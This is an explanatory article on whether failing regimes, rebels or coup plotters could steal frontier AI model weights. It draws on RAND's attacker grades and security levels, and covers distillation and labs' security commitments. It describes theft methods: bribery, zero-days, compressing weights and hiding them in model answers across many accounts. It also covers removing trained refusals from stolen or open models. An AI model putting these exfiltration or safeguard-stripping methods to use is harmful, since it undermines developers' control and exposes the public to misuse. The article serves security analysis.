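# Could failing regimes, rebels or coup factions steal frontier AI model weights?

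## What are model weights, and why would a losing side want to steal them?

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. A language model such as GPT or Claude consists of a very long list of these numbers and a comparatively short program that multiplies them with whatever the user types to produce an answer. Anyone with a copy of the list can run the model without its developer. That makes the weights of a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, about the most valuable thing a thief could take from an AI company. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts on the problem and considered thieves up to and including nation-states running high-priority operations. Much less has been written about weaker thieves, such as governments close to collapse, rebel armies and officers plotting a coup. They have less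 to lose than a stable state and, usually, far fewer hackers.

Weight files take up terabytes because they contain so many numbers. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the investor Tunguz. They take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, or 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, a common format. RAND cited an estimate that GPT-4's weights already took up terabytes in 2023. Moving that much data out of a company's systems, known as exfiltration, is easier to detect than moving a document. But a thief who succeeded would avoid the cost of training and pay only to run the model. RAND's report puts the cost of training at $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that such models read and write.

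Nobody can take back a stolen copy of a model's weights. The original stays where it was, so the victim may not even notice the theft. A developer can reset every password after a break-in, but it can't change the weights on someone else's disk. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

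An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. A closed model stays on the developer's computers, and customers reach it through an app or a paid interface. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor its use, ban customers or withdraw it. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor quoted in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, compares an open-weight model to a helper you take home and use however you like. Someone who stole a closed model could use it the same way.

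### Who is losing, and why they gamble

A failing regime is a government at serious risk of losing power through war, revolt or economic collapse. A recent example is Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria. A rebel offensive that began in late November 2024 drove him out of the country in eleven days. A rebel movement is an organised armed group fighting a government, such as the Tamil Tigers, who fought the Sri Lankan state for a quarter of a century until the army destroyed them in 2009. A coup faction is a group inside the state, usually officers or officials, trying to seize power. The Turkish officers who sent tanks and aircraft into Ankara and Istanbul on 15 July 2016 were one such faction, and they had lost by the next day.

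A losing side might attempt a theft this hard and this provocative partly because of what political scientists call gambling for resurrection, a term George Downs and David Rocke used in a 1994 article about leaders at war. A leader who expects to lose office if the war ends badly has little more to fear from a worse defeat, so a long shot at victory attracts him even when it is a terrible bet for the country. Suppose that peace today leaves the country 10 worse off and the leader out of office, while fighting on has a one-in-ten chance of leaving the country 20 better off and a nine-in-ten chance of leaving it 40 worse off. For the country, the expected value of fighting on is 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 40 = −34, much worse than −10. But the leader fights on because it gives him a one-in-ten chance of keeping his job, and peace gives him none.

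The same calculation applies to stealing weights. In a short blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee points out that a state damages its diplomatic relations if the world learns it stole an American model. A regime that expects to fall within months has little reason to care about later sanctions. Many rebels are already under sanctions, and officers who have launched a coup face treason charges whether or not they steal a model.

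This explains only why a losing side would take risks. The stolen weights would also have to help before the side is defeated, and a language model does not win battles on its own. Assad had eleven days, and there were more obvious long shots to try. If the theory fits weight theft at all, it probably best fits a regime or rebel leadership that expects defeat in a year or two, and least fits a coup faction, unless the plotters steal the weights before attempting the coup.

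### The easier routes

Even for a desperate leader, stealing a model makes sense only if it offers something he could not get more easily another way. The easiest alternative is to download an open-weight model, which costs nothing beyond the computers to run it.

The best open-weight models trail the best closed models by a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by taking the best open-weight model's score on a common index and finding the first day a publicly available closed model reached it. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, stood at 368. A three-month lag is not unusual, since several earlier flagship open-weight models trailed by two to six months on the day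 they were released. The research institute Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months from January to May 2026.

The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider on hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, Barry found that the top open-weight model on cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese firm Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI, testing earlier models in July, had put the cyber lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, a late-November news report from Tom's Hardware, cites a projection that the general lag could grow to nine months as the United States tightens access to chips. Raschka's measurement a week later does not show that increase yet.

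Because freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by three to seven months, a stolen model would lose its advantage over them within a year. For propaganda, translation or planning supplies, a regime would hardly notice the difference. The difference matters more where the other side also has the newest models. AISI describes the cyber gap as preparation time, in which defenders who have the best closed systems can repair their software before attackers get comparable tools. Attackers who stole the weights would have those tools without waiting for free models to catch up.

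These lags also understate what a successful thief might find, because they are measured between released models. Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Banerjee sees decent value in stealing an unreleased model, mainly because it could speed up the thief's own AI research. A government about to fall has no use for faster AI research, but it might know of another government that does.

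Paying for access to a closed model is nearly as easy as downloading an open-weight one, and gets the customer a stronger model. It is also cheap. AISI spent roughly $85 on a run of 100 million tokens with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But developers of closed models watch for misuse, refuse some requests and close accounts. CBS News reports that Anthropic banned and reported users whose work with Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons. In August 2026 Epoch AI noted that OpenAI and Anthropic kept their strongest hacking capability behind special access programmes, and a regime under siege would have little hope of being admitted to one. Ordinary access is harder to deny, because a grey market of resellers hides customers' identities and locations. But a regime that depended on a reseller could lose the service when it needed it most.

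The remaining route is distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, describes it as a cheap way to move skills from a large "teacher" model into a smaller "student". A customer asks the teacher many questions, saves the answers and trains the student on them, without breaking in or obtaining the teacher's weights.

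Distillation works well enough to alarm the American government. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint warning about what they called industrial-scale distillation by AI companies based in China. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies accused Moonshot of drawing millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models, and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens, through fraudulent accounts and resellers that strip out identifying details. The agencies said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker claim than saying that the government ordered them. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development.

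For a losing side, distillation is the least promising of the three. The student model is weaker than its teacher, as Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, conceded in an April 2026 memorandum, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Training the student also takes chips, engineers and months without disruption, which is harder for a rebel movement than for the six firms in the warning, whose business is building models. A rebel movement also has no need to distill a model itself, because Moonshot and Z.ai publish the weights of their Kimi and GLM models. If the agencies are right, part of what these firms extracted from American models is already free to download.

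### What only theft gives

Only theft would give a losing side the most capable models with no monitoring, no refusals and no risk of being cut off. A stolen model might still refuse some requests at first, because the copy would include any safeguards trained into the weights, though not the filters that the developer runs alongside the model. Thieves could soon remove the trained safeguards. AISI says such training is often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights, and CBS News found more than 8,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face under "abliterated", the slang for a model whose users have removed its refusals.

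Free models can also be used without effective safeguards, which further weakens the case for theft. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, but AISI, which does not, also reported that safeguards did little to hinder its tests of earlier open-weight models. A thief would therefore gain a few months' lead in capability over someone who downloads a free model, perhaps more if the stolen model is unreleased.

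Several of the motives Banerjee lists do not apply to a losing side. It could not sell access to the public more cheaply than the original developer, for example, because it lacks the data centres. The two motives that remain are stripping the safeguards to use the model for work the developer would refuse, such as mass surveillance or weapons development, and selling the copy to another state. Banerjee suggests a price above $100 million but doubts it, since a free model a few months behind removes most of the copy's value. A bankrupt regime might accept much less, or trade the copy for arms or a safe place of exile, though this last idea is speculation with no known case behind it. Banerjee thinks it very unlikely that weak groups will gain the means to rob AI companies, and worries more about strong states.

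Whatever the motive, the thief still needs chips to run the model. One of Nvidia's Rubin chips has 288 gigabytes of memory, according to Tom's Hardware. At one byte per weight, just storing the weights of a model the size of Kimi K3 would fill about ten of these chips.

The motive is therefore narrow, and strongest for an actor that needs the newest capability, cannot buy it openly, has some months left and owns or can borrow the hardware. The next question is whether such an actor could steal a frontier model's weights itself or would need a capable foreign intelligence service to do it. RAND sorts attacking operations into five grades by their resources and capabilities, but no one is known to have placed failing regimes, rebel movements and coup factions individually on that scale, so their grades have to be inferred from what they have managed before.

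## How much skill, money and time does it take to steal frontier weights?

The skill, money and time needed to steal a model's weights depend on how well the owner guards them, so any estimate needs one scale for attackers and another for defences. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) proposed both, drawing on RAND's expert interviews. Others have since adopted them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up on protecting research know-how, reprints the attacker grades unchanged. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) takes the highest grade of attacker as the threat to plan for. It is a draft from a non-profit task force that worked with security staff from the leading AI companies.

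Stolen know-how would be of little use to a besieged government because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain, a training method helps only someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it.

### Five grades of attacker

Nevo and colleagues grade attacking operations by "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5. Each grade describes a typical operation and also covers others that are about as capable or somewhat less capable.

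| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted attacks by better ones |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
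| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; only insiders start with access to the victim | Famous criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, in a variety of professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and the interception of communications | Leading state-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies |
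| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most |

The budget grows a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and again from OC4 to OC5, but only tenfold from OC3 to OC4. The bigger change at OC4 is in resources that money does not buy quickly: existing infrastructure, the powers of a state, and a hundred people who between them know hacking, spying and physical operations.

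A rebel movement with millions of dollars does not meet the definition of OC3 unless it also has ten experienced security professionals and attack infrastructure already in place. Nevo and colleagues do list terrorist organisations as an example at this level, alongside leading criminal hacking groups. Several rebel movements carry the terrorist label, and some have been rich. But Nevo and colleagues warn that the examples are only there to help the reader's intuition, and that the definition overrides them.

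Nevo and colleagues put insiders in the same grade as criminal syndicates because a company has to invest about as much to defend against either. An employee who steals weights has far less money and hacking skill than a syndicate, but starts with access that the syndicate would have to gain.

OC4 includes "many foreign intelligence agencies across the world", not only those of the great powers, so a failing regime might have an agency that qualifies. Ten million dollars is not much for a government, even a nearly bankrupt one. But it is only $100,000 for each of the hundred people over the year, which would hardly cover their pay and equipment if the service had to start from nothing. Poverty alone doesn't rule a state out. Nevo and colleagues cite a defector's estimate that North Korea spends 10 to 20 per cent of its military budget, or roughly $400 million to $800 million, on hacking.

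Time is the harder requirement for a losing side to meet. A regime that foresees defeat in a year or two could have just enough time for one OC4 operation. Assad's government fell eleven days after the final offensive began, about as long as an OC1 amateur attempt takes.

The grades describe operations, so the same group can work at different grades. A capable hacking group counts as OC2 when it attacks at random or gives a target low priority. According to Nevo and colleagues, the most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so they could add a weight theft without giving up much else. A small intelligence service under siege might have to drop all its other work to attempt one, including the spying on opponents that keeps the regime in power.

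### Thirty-eight ways to get closer

Nevo and colleagues list 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code on the victim's machines, misusing genuine passwords and keys, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing that system, for instance by finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure server. A fifth covers weaknesses specific to AI, such as flaws in the software used to train and run models. The rest are unusual access to data or networks (wiretaps, for example), physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which means bribing, blackmailing or planting people.

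Most of the attack vectors are listed because someone had already used them successfully against a real system. A few are included because most of the experts who commented thought they were likely to emerge, or because several experts testified to cases that nobody has made public.

The experts then estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely each grade of attacker was to succeed with each vector. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent, 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, 3 means 40 to 60, 4 means 60 to 80, and 5 means more than 80. Each score is for one operation against an average technology company with only commonly available security. If a vector consists of beating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts assumed the company had that defence.

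Success here means progress towards the weights. A hacker who gets into a random laptop with no useful permissions has not succeeded, but one who gains a foothold that leads closer to the weights has, even if several more steps remain. These are the scores for ten of the vectors:

| Attack vector | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking employees into giving access (social engineering) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
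| Finding and using a single zero-day | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Having zero-days at scale | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Digital access to a network with no outside connection | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Bribing an employee or winning their cooperation | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired (candidate placement) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 2 |

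A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not know about and so has not fixed. An OC3 operation is likely to find or buy one and use it. According to Nevo and colleagues, zero-days sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million each, so a syndicate with a million dollars could afford several cheap ones but not the most expensive. A company with several independent layers of security has a fair chance against an attacker with two zero-days, who would run out of them before getting through every layer, but it may not have a fair chance against an attacker with fifty.

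States can collect newly found software flaws in ways that others can't. In Luisa Rodriguez's interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, the report's lead author described two. China requires any researcher or organisation with a presence in the country to report new flaws to the government, which passes them on to its own hackers. Attackers at OC4 or OC5 can also break into the channels that researchers use to report flaws to software makers, which gives them a steady supply of other people's discoveries. A failing regime could quickly pass a law like China's, but it would learn little unless the country had many security researchers who were finding flaws.

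Bribery has the same score at OC3 and OC4, so a state's resources give it little advantage in bribing employees until the top grade. That score is for an average technology company and the most capable attacker in the grade, so we can't infer from it whether a losing side could find and recruit the right employee at an AI company. The scores for planting a job candidate differ much more, at 1 for OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. This is presumably because planting a candidate takes patience. The service has to find someone an AI company would want to hire, get them through the interviews and wait for them to reach a useful post, all without losing their loyalty.

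The scores for violence have to be read differently, because the experts were estimating whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the costs and risks, as well as whether the attack would work. Nevo and colleagues note that states have soldiers who train for much harder targets than a data centre, but that a military takeover would bring enormous costs and probably retaliation. The score of 1 for OC4 therefore reflects fear of the consequences at least as much as lack of ability. A regime that expects to fall anyway has less to fear, so its true score might be higher. But its soldiers would still have to reach the data centre, so this mostly matters where the weights are stored in the regime's own territory.

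#### Eight vectors or a dozen?

Nevo and colleagues put the number of attack vectors that only the strongest attackers can manage at eight in one place and about a dozen in another.

They state a rule for the eight: a score of 1 for OC1 to OC3, and a score above 1 for OC4 or OC5. Applied to their published scores, the rule actually picks out nine:

- planting backdoors (hidden ways in) in the products that control access
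- model extraction, which means reconstructing weights from a model's answers
- side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from physical traces such as a machine's power use
- evading locks, cameras and other physical access controls
- breaking into tamper-resistant hardware
- armed break-in
- military takeover
- candidate placement
- organisational leverage, such as pressure through someone with influence over the company

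Military takeover rises above 1 only at OC5. Leaving it out gives eight, which may be what happened.

The larger count has no stated rule, and its vectors are described only as likely infeasible for non-state actors and feasible for states. One guess is that it also includes vectors where states are much more capable but have no monopoly. Adding the two vectors where the score jumps from 2 to 4, zero-days at scale and wiretaps, would bring the total to eleven. The exact number matters less than it seems, because a score of 1 still allows a chance of up to one in five.

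Six of the nine vectors depend on having trained people in or near the company, or influence over it, while the other three are mainly technical. By the experts' scores, a strong state's advantage over a criminal gang or a rich rebel movement comes as much from spies and specialists on the spot as from better hackers.

#### From one step to a whole theft

Each score covers one attack vector, but a theft usually takes several steps, and the chances multiply. If a theft takes three independent steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of success (the middle of score 4), it succeeds about one time in three (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). At 30 per cent each (the middle of score 2), it succeeds fewer than three times in a hundred (0.3³ = 0.027). An attacker who is a little over twice as likely to succeed at each step is therefore more than ten times as likely to steal the weights.

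The sum is too simple and could be wrong in either direction. An attacker who fails at one step can try again or switch to another vector, and Nevo and colleagues point out that weakness to a single vector is often enough to compromise a company's security. But a failed attempt may alert the defenders. Retrying also helps most when an attacker has time for many attempts, and losing sides are short of time.

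### Five levels of defence

Security levels for defences run from SL1 to SL5, and each matches the attacker grade of the same number. A system at SL1 can likely stop amateur attempts, SL2 most professional opportunists, SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL4 most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions. Nevo and colleagues make a weaker claim for SL5, that such a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use WSL for the protection of weights and ISL for the protection of research know-how, but their WSL levels are the same as the SL levels.

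The scores link the two scales, because each protective measure first appears at the lowest security level whose matching attackers scored above 1 on the vector it is meant to block. Organisational leverage, for instance, scored 1 for OC3 and 3 for OC4, so investor vetting first appears at SL4. Nevo and colleagues then adjusted the lists with the experts. They offer the result as benchmarks, not a standard that companies must meet.

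SL1 is what a reasonably careful firm already does, with access controls, a second check at login and commercial security products. SL2 requires doing the same things thoroughly, keeping the weights only on servers, and using outside testers. It is not designed to stop insiders, although they are among the biggest risks at that level. At SL3, staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying hard, the company runs an insider-threat programme, and a thief has to get through two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a chip is processing it. SL5 requires eight layers, and all copies of the weights except those that serve customers must stay on a network with no connection to the outside world.

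Taken together, the two scales imply that weights at SL2 should be safe from a lone professional with $10,000, but not from ten professionals with a million dollars and several months. Stealing them at SL3 takes something like a hundred people, a year, $10 million and the backing of a state. At SL4 it takes a thousand people and up to a billion dollars. A rich rebel movement could at best hope to rob a company at SL2, unless an insider gives it an unusual advantage. The threat from such groups therefore depends heavily on which level the leading AI companies have reached.

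In 2024 Nevo and colleagues judged that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that the necessary measures might take about five years. Thiergart and colleagues are trying to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Their design keeps the most sensitive weights in enclaves, each inside one building, where only approved and signed code can run. A physical limit on each enclave's outgoing connection would stop the weights from leaking even if every other measure failed.

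### Moving terabytes out

That limit works because the weights are so large. A 2-terabyte file would take about 18.5 days to leave a server that can send at most 10 megabits a second to the outside. Over an uncapped link of 10 gigabits a second, it would take 27 minutes. A model's size is therefore an obstacle only if the owner restricts outgoing traffic or watches it closely.

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a data centre over the network. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) credits the proposal to Greenblatt (2024), who noticed that a model's answers are much smaller than the model itself, so a company can let the answers out and still make stealing the weights take prohibitively long. The limit works against any kind of attacker, because if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the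 network, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains. Anthropic already uses egress limits, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). They don't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about these limits. Some thought the limits were an extremely useful defence that would barely affect legitimate customers, while others thought they were ineffective and bad for business. A thief's best way around the limits is to compress the weights into a smaller file.

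#### What compression can do

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) tests how far a thief could shrink a model. Companies already store weights at reduced precision to save memory, but the compressed model has to work well immediately, which limits how far they can go. A thief can accept much more damage during the transfer and repair it later with a short period of further training. Weights usually start at 16 bits each, and careful everyday compression reduces that to about 4.

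Brown and colleagues started with Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model with 1.5 billion weights, and measured the damage from compression with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on school and professional subjects. The original model answered 56.5 per cent of the questions correctly. After compression and repair, it scored 54.9 per cent at 1.15 bits per weight and 48.4 per cent at 0.58 bits. To check that the repair training was not just teaching the model afresh, they gave the same training to a model with random weights, which scored 25.6 per cent, about the same as guessing. They call the result at 1.15 bits a sixteenfold compression, although 16 bits divided by 1.15 is nearer to fourteen.

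The larger model they tested, the 7-billion-weight Qwen2-7B, did worse. Its score fell from 70.5 per cent to 65.5 per cent at about 3 bits per weight, and to 48.5 per cent at 1.5 bits. It had received a twentieth as much repair training as the smaller model, 50 million tokens against a billion, which may explain the difference. Their summary claims that thieves could compress models 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs". The results support this for the smaller model at the low end of that range, but support it less well elsewhere. The figure for extreme compression comes from Meta's Llama-3-70B. They could reduce its weights to 0.1 bits each, 160 times smaller, and still reconstruct them closely, but they did not run the full tests of whether the reconstructed model could still perform its tasks. Nobody has published a test on a frontier model.

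How much compression speeds up the transfer of the 2-terabyte file depends on how the company stores its weights. At 10 megabits a second, the full file takes 18.5 days to transfer. Compressing it to 1.15 bits per weight cuts that to about 1.3 days if the company stores each weight in two bytes, or 2.7 days if it uses one byte. A defender who might have had more than two weeks to notice the theft would then have one to three days.

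The repair needn't cost much. Brown and colleagues used a billion tokens, about 0.014 per cent of the data on which Qwen2 was originally trained. If the same share sufficed for GPT-4, which reportedly cost $78 million to train, the repair would cost about $11,000. The thief would also need enough linked chips to train the entire model, which takes far more memory than running it. A regime or rebel movement without a data centre would struggle to get those chips, though a foreign patron would not.

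#### Hiding the traffic

Brown and colleagues also modelled a thief who cannot simply send the file, because the company inspects everything that leaves its servers. The thief controls many customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights inside the model's ordinary answers to them. The number of days this takes is

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s),

where M is the size of the model in bits, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the number of bits that an average customer receives each day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. For a model like GPT-4 they assumed 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits, compression to one thirty-second, up to 200,000 accounts, and a hidden share of up to one tenth.

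At the upper end of those assumptions, a service that sends only text would take 6,000 days, more than sixteen years, to leak the uncompressed model, or about 190 days with compression. If the average customer also receives one image a day, the service sends far more data, and the times fall to 118 days without compression and just under 4 days with it.

Compression also raises a thief's chance of success, most of all against a company that watches its systems well. Brown and colleagues assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of detection each day, because they expected the thief to act cautiously. With text and images, the slow theft without compression would then go unnoticed 89 per cent of the time, and the fast one with compression nearly always. If the daily chance were 5 per cent, the slow theft would succeed about twice in a thousand attempts and the fast one 83 per cent of the time.

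Two of the assumptions should make this route unattractive to weak groups. The first is the 200,000 accounts. With 2,000, the quickest of the thefts with text and images would take a year. The second is that the thief has already broken into the server and reached the unencrypted weights, which is the step the attacker grades cover. Brown and colleagues left out hardware protections such as confidential computing, and the effort of compressing the weights on the victim's own machines, which a defender might notice. Their work shows that the last step of a theft is easier than the file's size suggests, but it doesn't make the earlier steps easier.

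### How far to trust the scale

The scores rest on the judgement of experts, most of whom commented on only a minority of the 38 vectors. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 who worked for frontier AI companies and six government information security specialists. The published scores are what Nevo and colleagues call a conceptual "center of mass" of these opinions, not an average, and they exclude opinions that known cases contradicted. This method is sensible when experiments aren't possible, but readers can't tell from a score of 3 whether everyone said 3 or half said 1 and half said 5.

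The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and about attackers up to OC3. They agreed much less about spying, physical intrusion, supply chains and attackers at OC4 and OC5, and were especially divided over zero-days at scale and side-channel attacks. Opinions on defences ranged from the view that the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker to the view that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The scale is therefore most reliable for criminal gangs and, by extension, rebel movements, and least reliable for a foreign intelligence service that might steal the weights for them.

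Estimates based on published cases probably understate what the strongest states can do, and therefore how far ahead of a collapsing regime they are. Many of the national-security experts said that the public never learned of the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about.

The scores also date from 2024. Nevo and colleagues marked seven vectors as likely to change very quickly, including social engineering and all five AI-specific ones. They did not mark zero-day discovery, although AI models have since become good at hacking.

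A more basic difficulty is that the grades form a single scale, and each includes all the abilities of the grades below it. That suits a criminal gang that adds skills as it grows into something like a state agency, but it doesn't suit failing regimes, rebels and plotters, whose abilities are uneven. A rebel army may have thousands of armed men and nobody who can write an exploit. A dictator's secret police may be expert at blackmail and wiretaps at home and helpless abroad, and a colonel planning a coup may command the guards outside a data centre without having any hackers. Nevo and colleagues partly allow for this at OC3, where each score describes whichever member of the grade is best at that attack. But this means no real OC3 actor is likely to have all the OC3 scores at once, since the syndicate that finds the zero-day and the employee who can walk up to the server are probably different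 actors. A rebel army or a colonel therefore has to be graded separately on each attack vector to be placed fairly.

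## How well are frontier weights protected today?

How much a weak thief could achieve depends on how well the leading AI companies protect their weights, which outsiders can't look up. Thiergart (2025) noted in the conference talk *Security* that none of these companies publicly states its RAND security level. Instead, they mostly describe the attackers they hope to stop. Those descriptions suggest that the best-defended weights are reasonably safe from criminals and rebels, but much less safe from a determined state. Outsiders have publicly checked very little of this.

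### What Anthropic claims

For its first two and a half years, Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy set stricter protection for more dangerous models. Its grades, called AI Safety Levels (ASL), are separate from RAND's levels. Anthropic described ASL-2 security as a defence against opportunistic theft of weights, and ASL-3 security as suitable against sophisticated non-state attackers. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes this as a precaution, because the company expected that its next models might soon need the protection.

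Anthropic's ASL-3 standard was to be "highly protected against non-state attackers attempting to steal model weights". The standard covered hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees, and state programmes that use broad techniques without singling Anthropic out. It excluded states that target Anthropic specifically, for example with a new sequence of steps from the first break-in to the weights, and about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can build such attacks around zero-days. Anthropic reasoned that the model would add little to the ability of such capable attackers to do harm.

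Anthropic's security commitments cover some employees but not others. It promised to handle "basic" insider risk, meaning people without even temporary access to the systems that process weights. On 14 May 2025, days before it released Opus 4, it amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders (Anthropic, 2026). Until then it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the revision minor.

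Anthropic does not discuss failing regimes or rebels as such, so placing them against its 2025 standard takes some inference:

| Possible thief | Did Anthropic aim to stop it under ASL-3? |
|---|---|
| A rebel movement's own hackers | Yes, like other terrorist or criminal groups |
| A failing regime trying familiar techniques on many companies | Yes |
| The same regime with a new attack built for Anthropic | No |
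| Rebels with state backing who can build attacks around zero-days | No |
| An employee without access to systems that process weights | Yes |
| An employee with that access | No |
| Any employee working under a state's control | No |

Anthropic therefore did not promise to stop the employee a thief would most like to recruit. Such a person may still meet resistance. Anthropic's 2024 plans for ASL-3 included requiring several people to approve any access to weights, granting that access only temporarily, and giving researchers tools that never touch the weights directly. The company also planned to plant fake weights that would set off an alarm when opened. The standard is less clear about staff at the cloud companies whose machines hold copies of the weights, because its insider rules concern Anthropic's own workforce.

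#### What changed in 2026

Anthropic had committed to pause development if a model reached the next level of danger before the matching protections were ready, but it dropped that approach in February 2026. The company now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if competitors match them, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI.

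The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. Anthropic still commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, but it has moved anything stronger into a separate column of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. One recommendation is security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once models can substitute for the rare experts who could design new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate the work of top research teams. Another is control over insiders, including the chief executive, so that nobody could get around the company's own rules on using its models.

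For models in the biological and chemical case, Anthropic says companies should be able to withstand well-resourced teams, such as a programme with millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs. That is a much smaller operation than the hundred people and $10 million that RAND pairs with SL4. A rich rebel movement could raise the money, and a failing regime could probably find both the money and the people. Anthropic adds that the right level of security depends on the strongest plausible attacker not restrained by a credible agreement, so this example alone doesn't set the requirement. Still, its recommendation implies that ASL-3 would not be enough for such a model.

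Anthropic (2026) also publishes a roadmap of security goals, last revised in October. It hopes to remain highly protected against most attackers but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". Its main goal is to complete most of a long list of improvements to its internal systems by July 2027. It has not published the full list because the details would help thieves.

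The roadmap also shows how hard it is to reach the highest security levels. One project was to model, on a small scale, how Anthropic would work on networks cut off from the outside world. In May the company delayed the project to put staff on more ordinary improvements, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records its doubts that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had a working prototype and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but it had put little of this effort into matching physical security. It has since added goals for guarding data centres, because it is building more of its own. Weak physical security matters more when the attacker can send soldiers to a building than when the attacker is a hacker.

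### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European rules

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, rewritten in April 2025, sets two thresholds for how dangerous a model is, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High needs security controls, which OpenAI describes mostly by type, such as layered defences, tight access management and outside audits. For Critical, OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level. This makes OpenAI harder to compare with Anthropic, because outsiders can't tell from a list of controls whether a particular kind of thief would get through.

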